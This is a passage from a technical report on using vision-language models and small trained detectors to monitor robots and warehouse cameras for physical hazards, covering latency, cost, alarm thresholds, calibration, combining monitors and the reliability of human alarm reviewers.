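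However, 3.10 seconds is far too long for a red label. If the small model correctly predicts a collision half a second ahead but takes 3 seconds to answer, the stop comes about 2.5 seconds after the impact. In one example, HD-Guard gave a red label at 2.1 seconds for a robot that was about to hit a chair, before the point of no return at 4.4 seconds. If 2.1 seconds was when the frame was captured rather than when the answer arrived, the average latency would delay the stop until 5.2 seconds.

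Pu and colleagues argue that HD-Guard's tendency to warn early, by an average of 2.39 seconds, makes up for much of the delay. The remaining lag still averages about 0.7 seconds, and serious errors in individual clips can cancel out in an average. For example, a monitor that warns 6 seconds early in one clip and 1 second late in another is 2.5 seconds early on average, though neither warning is well timed.

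#### One, two, five or ten frames per second

Pu and colleagues also tested HD-Guard at one, two, five and ten frames per second after a first sign of risk. The overall score was 23.46 at one frame per second, peaked at 25.00 at five and was 24.88 at ten. They recommend five, arguing that one misses brief dangers and ten adds redundant images and slightly more premature warnings.

The evidence for choosing five frames per second over ten is weak, because a difference of 0.12 points across 438 clips could easily be due to chance. The share of warnings in the optimal phase was 13.7% at one frame per second and 16.2% at ten, a difference of 11 clips. Extra frames helped much less than one might expect from the sampling formula. The test kept HD-Guard's initial check for signs of risk at one frame per second, and a model still has to interpret the extra frames correctly. A site with very brief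 hazards should also test the initial rate.

### Finding the last moment to intervene

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify the last moment when someone could have prevented an injury. Their benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, includes 287 generated videos of 5 to 10 seconds, based on reports from US hospital emergency departments. Five people labelled each video, and the researchers kept only the videos for which the labellers closely agreed on the time.

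Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with answers within 0.5 seconds of the human average in 56% of videos and an average error of 0.75 seconds. GPT-5 was that close in about 8% of videos. This is no better than guessing, since a random time in an 8-second video would be within 0.5 seconds of the right one about 12% of the time.

A correct answer on this test might not prevent an injury. An answer counts as correct up to half a second after the last moment for action. The monitor also needs to warn well before that moment to leave time for its own latency and the response to the warning.

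Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *VLESA*, reported much higher figures on the same videos. Their monitor, also called VLESA, infers a person's goal and predicts their next action. A small VLM, trained on 'safe' and 'unsafe' actions, then judges whether that action is dangerous given the goal. VLESA flagged danger at the exact labelled frame in 43% of videos, within 0.5 seconds of it in 72%, and within 1.0 second in 81%. With a model without this training as the judge, the figures were 19%, 40% and 47%, so the training made the monitor more sensitive.

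These figures can't be compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 56%. Gemini had to choose one time in the whole video, while VLESA succeeded if it flagged any frame close to the right time. Earlier false alarms did not lower its score, and a monitor that flagged every frame would score 100%. Hu and colleagues tested two frames per second, so a tolerance of 0.5 seconds gave VLESA three chances instead of one. Three independent chances, each with a 43% success rate, would produce at least one success 81% of the time. VLESA achieved only 72%, so its better scores at wider tolerances are not evidence of good timing.

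In a separate test, the trained judge recognised 89% of unsafe actions but also flagged about 10% of safe ones. At two frames per second, a 10% rate would produce a false alarm about every five seconds on average, though errors would probably cluster in neighbouring frames. The test used still images paired with written descriptions of actions, so the rate on live video could be quite different.

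It is also unclear how many ASIMOV-2.0 videos show a real danger. Jindal and colleagues list 193 of the 287 as having no realistic injury, but Hu and colleagues describe the whole set as unsafe and use 189 videos with labelled intervention times. This discrepancy makes both sets of results harder to interpret.

Newer models may be better at finding key moments. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds at finding events such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. It also reports sub-second latency, which would remove much of the delay in HD-Guard. But the events in that test were steps in robot tasks, not hazards. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 1.4 metres in 0.96 seconds, so an error acceptable for deciding when to start the next task could still cause a collision.

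### Latency and running cost

*PaSBench-Video* gave models as much time as they needed, so its scores do not account for response time. It measured response times separately on 20 May 2026. The fastest model, GPT-5.4 mini, took a median of 3.5 seconds per window, while the median gap between the first sign of danger and the accident was 3.0 seconds. In more than half of the accident videos, a typical answer from this model would therefore have arrived after the accident, even if the model had recognised the danger at once.

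The slowest answers matter more than the typical ones. For most models, the slowest 5% of calls took more than about two to five times as long as the median call. Two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, took over 100 seconds per window on a single high-end graphics processor, so small models are not necessarily fast.

These delays partly reflect the test's design. Each call contained up to 31 frames, and the answer had to include a reason, a recommended action and an updated summary. A shorter answer should arrive sooner. The cloud model in the robot simulations by Peña-Narvaez and colleagues averaged only 1.14 seconds. Each call in *PaSBench-Video* also needed the previous call's summary, so the calls could not simply run in parallel. At 3.5 seconds per call, GPT-5.4 mini could have processed only about one in twelve of the windows in the test.

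Faster models may also be less accurate. In ASIMOV-2.0, the smaller, faster versions of commercial models generally scored lower than the larger ones. Jindal and colleagues found that giving the smaller models more time to reason narrowed the gap in one of the image tests, but the extra reasoning uses up some of the time they save.

Cost was the other obstacle. *PaSBench-Video* estimated that monitoring one camera for a day, at 28,800 windows, would cost over $2,000 with the leading commercial models, up to $12,000 with Claude Opus 4.7, and $49 to $109 with open models. The estimate assumes one window every 3 seconds, as in the warehouse, but the test used ten times as many. For 20 cameras, the daily cost would be up to about $240,000 with Claude Opus 4.7 and $980 to $2,180 with open models.

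Prices fall quickly, but the rate varies. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given level of performance may fall 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. It also cites annual falls of about 3-fold and 24-fold in the cost of solving problems from two mathematics benchmarks. If prices fell 10-fold a year, the performance that cost $12,000 per camera in May 2026 would cost $1,200 in May 2027, or $24,000 a day for the warehouse. If they fell 3-fold, the warehouse would still pay about $80,000 a day, so a site should not assume the faster rates when it budgets for video monitoring.

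A site can reduce computation by calling a large model only when a lighter detector finds movement or a possible hazard, as HD-Guard does. The detector limits recall, because the large model never receives hazards that the detector misses. The site should therefore measure recall for the whole system, not just the large model.

### Timing a monitor on site

The test should replay recorded footage at normal speed, without pausing while the model works. For each alarm, the site should record when the camera captured the newest frame, when the verdict arrived, and when the forklift slowed or the message appeared on the supervisor's screen. All 20 cameras should run at once, since a monitor that is fast with one camera may slow down with 20.

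Staged events need varied starting times. If a 0.4-second event always begins just before the software takes a frame, a monitor that uses one frame per second will get an image of it every time. Ten copies, each starting a tenth of a second later in the one-second cycle than the last, would show that the monitor actually gets an image of about four in ten such events.

Each event should follow several minutes of ordinary work, so that premature warnings can occur. Two people should mark when the danger first becomes visible, without knowing when the monitor warned. If they disagree by a second, the site can score the warnings against both times and report the range.

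The site should then compare each warning with the lead time for that hazard. A monitor might warn of a leaning pallet ten minutes before it falls and of a moving forklift one second before it hits someone. The average would look excellent, but if the forklift needs two seconds to stop, the second warning would come too late. The site should therefore report the share of actionable warnings for each hazard, along with the slowest 5% of response times.

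## Choosing when to sound the alarm and adding other sensors

Without changing a monitor's model, a site can often make the monitor more useful by moving the alarm threshold, waiting for several windows to agree, or requiring confirmation from a second monitor. Each change affects misses, false alarms and delay.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose the warehouse tests four thresholds for the probability that the model gives to "hazard", and scales the results to a day with two hazard events and 1,000 safe look-alikes. These figures are illustrative:

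| Threshold | Hazards caught per day | False alarms per day | Extra false alarms per extra hazard caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 5 | – |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 30 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 100 | 233 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 300 | 1,000 |

Each lower threshold in the table catches more hazards, but the number of false alarms per additional hazard caught rises steeply. The site should keep lowering the threshold only while catching another hazard is worth the extra false alarms.

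Because the warehouse can accept only ten needless stops a day, it would have to set the threshold for stopping at 0.9 and miss 60% of the hazards. If it could accept 100 brief slowdowns a day, it could set the threshold for slowing at 0.5 and miss only 15%. It can also use both thresholds, so that a forklift slows at 0.5 and stops at 0.9.

Changing the threshold only trades missed hazards against false alarms, as the VERI results showed. Catching more hazards without adding false alarms requires a better model, a better view or another source of evidence.

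### Waiting for several windows to agree

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 10% of safe windows. If its errors were independent, it would flag two windows in a row only 1% of the time, and three in a row 0.1% of the time. But a parked forklift that looks dangerous in one window will probably look the same three seconds later. If a false alarm in one window makes a false alarm in the next 80% likely, the benefit is much smaller:

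| Successive windows that must agree | False alarms if errors are independent | False alarms if errors persist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6.4% |

Asking the same model the same question again has a similar weakness. GPT-5.5 usually gave the same verdict each time it was run on a TouchSafeBench clip, so a majority vote would have changed few verdicts.

Requiring three back-to-back 3-second windows to agree also delays the alarm by 6 seconds and misses any hazard that fills only two windows. The rule therefore suits a leaning pallet much better than a moving forklift. For the pallet, the site could compare windows several minutes apart or use a second camera at a different angle, because a change of light or viewpoint may remove the cause of the error.

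A Google DeepMind experiment shows how well repeated checks can tolerate errors when those errors are independent. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) studied robots that receive one short command at a time from a VLM. A success detector, also a VLM, checks whether the robot has finished before the next command. The researchers deliberately corrupted 10%, 30% or 50% of the detector's answers.

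An error rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, false reports of completion sharply reduced the robots' success, probably because the planner moved on too early. Missed completions did less damage because a later check could correct them. But the researchers made each error independent of the last, and they warn that a real detector may repeat the same error for a long time. At a 30% error rate, three checks in a row would all fail 2.7% of the time if errors were independent, but could all fail up to 30% of the time if the error persisted.

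### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. To measure this, researchers sort verdicts into groups of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of verdicts in group m and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 verdicts with 90% confidence, of which 70 are correct, and 100 with 60% confidence, of which 60 are correct. Its calibration error is ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10 percentage points. The average doesn't show that all of the error comes from the 90%-confidence verdicts, which are the most likely to trigger an alarm.

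Farooq and colleagues also checked whether the three small models they tested on robot recordings gave higher confidence to correct verdicts than to wrong ones. Qwen2.5-VL did in every configuration. With images alone, its correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.29 to 0.35, which is useful but modest. For InternVL with images alone, the correlation was negative. It was weak with up to 24 frames but reached −0.47 to −0.52 with 26 to 32 frames. In those configurations, accepting only confident verdicts would have favoured the wrong ones.

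Reversing InternVL's confidence would not be a safe fix, because the correlation for 26 to 32 frames became slightly positive, at 0.09 to 0.13, when the model also received robot data. A site therefore has to test confidence with the exact model, number of frames and inputs it will use.

Even Qwen2.5-VL's result is only weak evidence that its confidence is reliable when a scene is dangerous. Most of the frames were safe, and the model recognised almost none of the unsafe ones, so much of the correlation could come from confident, correct "safe" verdicts. A correlation also doesn't show that a model is calibrated. A model that was 99% confident whenever it was right and 98% confident whenever it was wrong would have a perfect correlation, but its probabilities would be almost useless.

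Scores that are well calibrated on a test set can overstate the risk on site because hazards are rarer there. Suppose half the test clips are hazardous, and 80% of the clips that score 0.8 are hazardous. Hazardous clips then get that score four times as often as safe ones. If only one clip in 500 is hazardous on site, the odds that a clip with the same score shows a hazard are 4 to 499, or a probability of about 0.8%.

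### Conformal thresholds

A site that can't trust a model's probabilities can still set a threshold from recordings of safe work. Suppose the warehouse collects 99 safe camera-shifts (eight hours from one camera) and notes the highest danger score in each. To limit false alarms to 5% of shifts, it sets the threshold at the 95th-lowest of these scores. If the next safe shift is like the recorded ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five and exceeding the threshold.

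This is a conformal threshold. It works with any score, however badly calibrated, but it guarantees less than it may appear to:

- It limits the share of shifts with at least one false alarm, not the number of alarms. The warehouse has 60 camera-shifts a day, so about three would contain a false alarm, but one of those could contain dozens.
- It says nothing about misses. A program that produced random scores would also meet the 5% limit.
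- It holds on average over many sets of recordings, so one unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low.

A false-alarm rate set per step allows many more alarms over a work shift than the same rate set per shift. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a simple classifier to predict failures from the internal activity of OpenVLA, a model that controls robots. With part of the camera image blocked, the classifier distinguished the steps just before a failure from earlier steps with an AUC of 0.972. They set the threshold so that only 5% of steps in ordinary runs would exceed it, but because each run has many steps, the monitor still gave an average of 3.32 warnings per run. Some of these may have been justified, since the robot failed in 43 of 100 ordinary runs in a separate test. Even so, a site that took 5% to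 mean one false alarm in 20 runs would get far more warnings than it expected.

The guarantee also requires future footage to resemble the recordings. Mahato and Ren point out that it may not hold if the setting changes or if each moment in the data depends on the last. When the camera image was shifted rather than partly blocked, their classifier's AUC fell to 0.689. In the warehouse, a moved camera, new racking or low winter sun could have a similar effect.

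*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured how far false-alarm rates can drift in several robot-failure monitors whose thresholds were set to give a rate of 5% on one set of recordings. A monitor that watched for lack of progress raised false alarms in about 7% of new attempts at the same tasks. Another, which read the robot model's internal activity, averaged 26.5% on tasks it had not been trained on. A site should therefore collect new safe footage and reset the threshold after any change to the cameras, layout or work.

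### Combining monitors with OR and AND

Suppose monitor A has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and monitor B has a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. An OR rule raises an alarm if either monitor does, so it misses only the hazards that both miss. If the monitors' errors are independent, its recall is 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 94%. An AND rule raises an alarm only if both monitors do, so under the same assumption its false-alarm rate is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%.

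| Rule | Recall, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Recall, greatest overlap | False alarms, greatest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 94% | 14.5% | 80% | 10% |
| A and B | 56% | 0.5% | 70% | 5% |

The last two columns show the results when the monitors make as many of the same errors as possible. OR then performs exactly like A alone, and AND exactly like B alone, so the site pays for a second monitor but gets no better performance than one could provide.

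Two VLMs that watch the same footage may miss many of the same hazards. In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested ten general-purpose models on 100 hazardous robot movements, and at least eight missed the same 26. Safe-Guard, a small monitor trained for the task, caught 22 of those 26. A second monitor is therefore more likely to help if it uses different evidence or was trained differently.

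Sounding the alarm when either monitor detects a hazard (OR) suits cases where a miss could be fatal and the response causes little disruption. Requiring both monitors to detect it (AND) suits messages to a supervisor, but a miss by either one blocks the message. HD-Guard combines the two rules. Its small model can stop the robot alone, but in doubtful cases the larger model must confirm the danger.

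#### Sentinel

Sentinel, the 2024 robot monitor mentioned at the start, raises an alarm if either of two very different checks finds a problem (Agia, 2026, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*). The first check compares the robot's successive plans. The robot's control model plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few, and then plans again, so successive plans overlap and should roughly agree about the movements they share. Sentinel samples many possible plans each time, measures how much they differ from the previous set, and adds up the differences over the run. A robot that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right soon builds up a high total.

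This first check uses a conformal threshold set from successful runs. It can't detect a robot that steadily does the wrong thing, such as placing an object in the wrong spot, so a VLM checks for such errors. The VLM receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and decides whether the robot is still on course. Either check can stop the robot.

Together, the two checks detected over 97% of failures in tests that included closing a box, covering an object and pushing a real chair. The conformal limit applies only to false alarms from the first check, and the VLM can add more. If the first check wrongly stopped 5% of good runs and the VLM wrongly stopped 10%, the two together could wrongly stop up to 15%.

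Both the VLM and the control models are now old. The VLM was GPT-4o, which took 14.0 seconds on average to reply, and the control models were an earlier type than those in many current robots. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the consistency check alone achieved a balanced accuracy of only 49% to 67% on three newer control models. That test left out the VLM, so it doesn't show how the two would perform together, but a buyer still can't assume that the 97% carries over to another robot.

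### Whether acting on an alarm helps

A correct alarm can still be useless if the response comes too late or costs more than the failure. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested this by saving the state of a simulated robot arm at many points in each run. They restored each state and compared the outcome of continuing the task with that of a scripted recovery, such as releasing the object and backing away. They also calculated the cost of stopping and restarting.

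One robot model failed in 66 attempts. Resuming from some saved point would have given at least a 50% chance of success in only 14 of them. Adding the scripted recovery raised this to 34, but the same recovery made matters worse in some other settings. The value of an alarm therefore depends on the response it triggers.

For stopping and restarting, the highest false-alarm rate worth accepting is:

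f* = p / (1 − p) × saving per failure / cost per false alarm

For the same robot model, the share of attempts that failed, p, was 13.7%, or 0.159 failures per success. The monitor that watched for lack of progress detected 88% of failures, but often late, so it saved an average of only 0.079 resets' worth of time per failure. Each false alarm wasted 1.24 resets' worth of time, because the robot had to abandon a good attempt and start again. The monitor would therefore break even if it raised false alarms in 0.159 × 0.079 / 1.24 = 1.0% of successful attempts. Its actual rate was 7.25%, so using it was worse than never intervening. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first moment would break even at a false alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the robot model and when the false alarms came.

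In the two main settings, none of the real monitors was shown to do better than never intervening, although most had scored well on standard measures of detection and timing. One monitor did reduce losses in some tests of a deliberately weakened robot that failed about a third of the time. Using the scripted recovery instead of a reset also reduced losses by a factor of 3 to 13.

These monitors were not VLMs, and every failure was a robot harmlessly running out of time. If each failure also caused damage worth ten resets, and every detected failure was stopped soon enough to prevent that damage, the break-even rate would rise from 1% to about 50%. A site therefore can't apply the 2% to 3% figure to dangerous events, but it can use the same calculation with its own costs. It may well find that it should switch off alarms that only prevent wasted time.

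A useful control is to stop the machine at random, as often as the monitor would. Shan and colleagues did this with a simulated robot that caused a hazard in 21.3% of trials. Random interruptions reduced this to 18.8%, while the Safe-Guard monitor, interrupting equally often, reduced it to 6.3%, so most of the improvement came from stopping the right movements.

### Small monitors trained for one task

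Safe-Guard has 1.7 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a typical VLM, and takes 32 milliseconds per check. Before the robot moves, its control model generates rough images of the planned movement's result. Safe-Guard estimates the risk from these images, the current camera views, the robot's position and the planned commands. If the risk is too high, the robot backs away and plans again.

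Shan and colleagues compared it with general-purpose VLMs and with Qwen3-VL-8B after training on the same data. The table shows balanced accuracy on 300 questions, on a larger set of new examples, and on tasks that were absent from training:

| Monitor | 300 questions | New examples | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.3% | – | – |
| GPT-6-Astra | 72.5% | – | – |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 73.0% | – | – |
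| Geometric collision check | 75.3% | 72.2% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained | 91.1% | 89.4% | 73.7% |
| Safe-Guard | 94.2% | 92.1% | 75.9% |

The general-purpose models had no training for the task and had to work out the robot's path from numerical commands, without the predicted images. With more information and an example of each type of hazard, the best of them reached 81.0%. Training on similar data explains much of the remaining gap, since the trained VLM came within about three points of Safe-Guard. Both trained monitors lost about 16 points on unseen tasks. The general-purpose models were not tested on those tasks, where they might compare better with the trained monitors, as they did with specialised judges in *FailBench*.

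Park and colleagues found a similar gap between Qwen3-VL-8B without extra training and a small detector that uses a robot model's internal activity. The detector achieved a balanced accuracy of 84.3% and took 0.001 seconds per step, while the VLM achieved 71.2% and took 2.343 seconds. However, the detector used a conformal threshold, while the VLM raised an alarm if it labeled even one frame a "failure". If a VLM wrongly flagged 1% of frames independently, it would raise a false alarm in 63% of successful 100-frame runs. A better alarm rule might have narrowed the accuracy gap, but not the speed gap.

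Both small monitors need access to the robot's control model, and training them requires collecting examples of failures. That effort is probably worthwhile for a robot that repeats a few known tasks. A general-purpose VLM is more useful for a camera above a warehouse aisle, where there are no planned commands to read and there may be hazards that nobody has recorded.

### Dividing the work between sensors

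In a layered design, laser scanners and speed limits handle hazards that depend on distance, while the VLM handles hazards that depend on interpreting the scene. Any layer can slow or stop the machine (an OR rule), so the false alarms from all the layers add up.

Shan and colleagues provide some evidence that one layer is not enough. In 400 simulated trials, a geometric check with exact knowledge of every object's position reduced trials with dangerous contact from 52 to 11, but trials in which the robot dropped or knocked something down only from 56 to 49. Safe-Guard reduced the latter to 25. A laser scanner has less information than the simulated check, so it would probably miss even more of these hazards, which another layer would have to catch.

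A VLM may not handle them well. When asked whether a knife would touch a person's hand, the general-purpose models tended to react to the knife and ignore where the hand was.

Speed limits make a slow VLM more useful because they give it more time. If the robot in the earlier stopping example slowed from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second, it would travel 1.5 metres instead of 4.5 during a 3-second latency, and its required lead time would fall from 2.0 to about 1.3 seconds.

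For the warehouse, the layers and their alarm rules could be:

| Layer | Hazard | Alarm rule | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner | Anything in the forklift's path | Object within stopping distance | Protective stop |
| Speed limit | Aisles that people share with forklifts | Always on | Lower top speed |
| VLM, low threshold | Worker walking towards an aisle | One window | Slowdown |
| VLM, high threshold | Leaning pallet | Three windows over several minutes | Message to the supervisor |

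The forklifts should also slow down if the VLM stops sending verdicts because of a lost connection or a blocked camera, and stay slow until the verdicts resume. Otherwise, they would keep driving as if the VLM had found no danger.

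## Adding a human reviewer

To deal with false alarms, a person can check each alarm before anyone acts on it. A reviewer who sees only the alarms can remove false ones but can't find hazards that the monitor missed. A reviewer who also watches the cameras can find some of those hazards, unless they overlook the same ones as the monitor.

### Reviewing only the alarms

If a reviewer must confirm each alarm before it takes effect, a hazard gets a response only when the model flags it and the reviewer agrees:

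overall recall = model's recall × share of true alarms the reviewer confirms

The second factor can't exceed 1, so overall recall can't exceed the model's. The same multiplication applies to false alarms:

remaining false alarms = model's false alarms × share of false alarms the reviewer passes

Suppose the warehouse's monitor has a recall of 90% and raises a false alarm in only 0.1% of its 576,000 daily windows. With two hazard events a day, it produces an average of 576 false alarms and 1.8 true ones. The reviewer confirms 90% of the true alarms and passes 5% of the false ones:

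| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards flagged per day | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Recall | 90% | 81% |
| False alarms per day | 576 | 29 |
| Precision | 0.3% | 5% |

At 20 seconds per alarm, the review takes about 3.2 hours a day. The reviewer removes 95% of the false alarms, but about 19 in 20 of the remaining alarms are still false. If each one stopped a forklift, the warehouse would have almost 30 needless stops a day, and it can accept only ten. To meet that limit, the reviewer would have to let through no more than 1.7% of false alarms, or the monitor's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.035%.

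The reviewer also dismisses 0.18 real hazards a day, or about 66 a year. Review spares the site 547 false alarms a day, roughly 3,000 for each additional hazard missed. In the earlier threshold example, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 avoided only 1,000 false alarms for each additional hazard missed, so review can be the better way to reduce false alarms. Both sets of figures are illustrative, and a site should make the comparison with its own.

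A reviewer who checked a random sample of the windows the monitor didn't flag would find few of the hazards it missed. The monitor misses 0.2 hazards a day. If each fills one window, checking 1,000 of these windows a day would turn up a missed hazard about once every eight years.

Some hazards are also too urgent to wait for review. If 30 alarms arrive together at a shift change, the reviewer takes ten minutes to get through them. A forklift that is about to hit someone should therefore slow down or stop without waiting for review, leaving the reviewer to decide when it may resume.

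### Watching the cameras as well

Now suppose that a person watches the footage independently and that either the person or the model can raise an alarm. The site misses a hazard only if both do:

joint miss rate = model's miss rate × share of the model's misses that the person also misses

If the person's misses are independent of the model's, the joint miss rate is the product of their individual miss rates. With a 10% miss rate for the model and 30% for the person, that is 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. But if the person misses 60% of the hazards that the model misses, the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. The person's overall miss rate can still be 30%, as long as they miss about 27% of the hazards that the model catches. A site therefore has to test the person and the model on the same events and count the hazards that both miss, because separate tests can't establish the joint miss rate.

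The person and the model will probably miss some of the same hazards because they depend on the same cameras. For example, neither can see a worker hidden behind a rack. The person may also pay less attention when the model raises no alarm, which would make them more likely to miss the hazards it missed.

This arrangement leaves all 576 false alarms in place. The warehouse could have one person review the alarms and another watch the cameras. Review alone would leave 19% of hazards without a response, and an independent watcher who misses 30% of hazards would reduce that to 5.7%.

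The 30% miss rate assumes that the person is looking at the right screen. If they watch one of the 20 cameras at a time, they have a 5% chance of watching the right one during a brief event, so they catch 0.05 × 0.7 = 3.5% of such events. Adding the person then lowers the joint miss rate only slightly, from 10% to 9.65%. Independent watching is therefore more practical for one or two dangerous places, such as a loading dock, than for a whole warehouse.

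### People miss rare hazards

A reviewer who confirms 90% of true alarms in a short test may confirm fewer in daily work, because people miss more targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that untrained people can miss at least 40% of targets when targets appear in 10% of searches or fewer. If the warehouse's reviewer missed 40% of true alarms, overall recall would fall from 81% to 54%.

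Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases together. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in daily work than in the later session. They may have tried harder when they knew it was a test, but a reviewer taking a site's acceptance test might do the same.

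Reviewers may also miss a rare type of target even when targets in general are common. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for banned items in luggage. Players spotted items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases, but spotted the 30 rarest items in only 27%, according to Medical Xpress (2013). Half the bags contained a target, so the misses weren't just a result of players getting used to empty bags. But players had fewer chances to learn what the rare items looked like, and they weren't professionals. Still, a warehouse reviewer who mostly confirms missing vests might become worse at recognising a worker trapped under a pallet.

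People miss even severe hazards more often when hazards are rare. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) reanalysed experiments in which drivers watched dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether they needed to act at once to avoid a collision. In the main experiment, 16 drivers saw hazards in 50% of clips in one session and 4% in another. Even for the quarter of hazards that other drivers had rated most dangerous, the miss rate was at least twice as high when hazards were rare. In another experiment, telling half the drivers about the effect beforehand made no difference. A reviewer with 20 seconds per clip has much more time to recognise a hazard, but a site shouldn't expect to solve the problem by warning reviewers about it.

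Reviewers may miss rare problems partly because they get bored and their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the searches. They followed a quarter of the searches by asking whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Shorter shifts might therefore help, but the experiment didn't test them.

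In the warehouse example, only 0.3% of alarms are true, so true alarms are rarer than the targets in most of these experiments. The monitor still makes the reviewer's job much easier. If each hazard fills one window, only about one in 288,000 of the original windows contains a hazard, so hazards are roughly 900 times more common among the alarms.

### Too much trust and too little

People can also rely too heavily on a monitor. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of people working with automated aids. They describe how people become complacent and check the automation less when other tasks compete for their attention. Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong alarm, or to overlook a problem because no alarm has sounded. Both affect experts as well as beginners. Practice alone doesn't overcome complacency, and neither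 training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

Automation bias would lead a reviewer who sees only alarms to accept too many false ones as real. If the reviewer also watches the cameras, the bias would make them miss more of the hazards that the model misses, so a joint miss rate calculated at 3% could be 6% or more in practice.

The opposite problem is the "cry wolf" effect, in which people respond more slowly or less often after many false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the many false alarms in most safety work to designers setting thresholds very low to avoid misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) tested student pilots on a task similar to flying while an alert system helped them watch for other aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied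 with alerts less often but did better at the flying task, perhaps because they were ignoring the alerts.

The effect doesn't always appear. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records of 497 alerts from real operations at five air traffic control centres. Of these alerts, 47% were false, but centres with more false alerts didn't have more missed or delayed responses to true ones. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded because they were already following the traffic. However, a comparison of five centres could easily miss a modest effect, and 47% is far below the warehouse's 99.7% share of false alerts.

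In a hospital study, the share of alarms that were critical was closer to the warehouse's share of true alarms. HealthDay reports that researchers used video to study 38 nurses caring for 100 patients at a children's hospital. Of the 11,745 alarms, 50 (about 0.4%) were critical. Nurses responded to these in about a minute on average, while the median response time for all alarms was 10.4 minutes. This suggests that people can pick out a few urgent alarms from thousands when they know the situation. But almost all the alarms were valid readings, not errors, and the nurses knew their patients. A remote reviewer may know only what a three-second clip shows of an aisle.

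#### Imperfect warnings on real video

*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) tested how people use imperfect warnings while watching moving footage. In the first experiment, 46 drivers watched dashcam clips of one to five seconds that all contained a hazard. In the part with warnings, a beep accompanied 80% of the hazards, so the warning system sometimes missed a hazard but never raised a false alarm. Drivers located hazards faster with a beep. A beep half a second before the hazard began saved about 0.4 seconds compared with no beep, and even one that came a tenth of a second late helped.

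A second experiment, with 48 other drivers, added false alarms and clips without hazards. The warning system was correct, whether it beeped or stayed silent, in 80% of clips for one group and 50% for the other. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with the beeps than without them. Apparently, drivers stopped using the warnings even when the system was correct in 80% of clips. By comparison, about one in 320 of the warehouse's alarms is correct.

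The second experiment also reduced the share of clips with hazards from 100% to 50%, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference. Drivers located hazards with an average accuracy of 93% without help, which left little room for improvement. Song and Wolfe suggest that warnings could be more useful when hazards are harder to detect or people are distracted. Both conditions apply to a reviewer with 20 cameras, but the experiment doesn't show whether that person would benefit from a warning system with so many false alarms.

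### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of results. A positive value means that the combination did better:

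| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, when people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. A site that measures only how much a monitor helps its reviewers could therefore miss that the monitor would do better alone, or the reverse.

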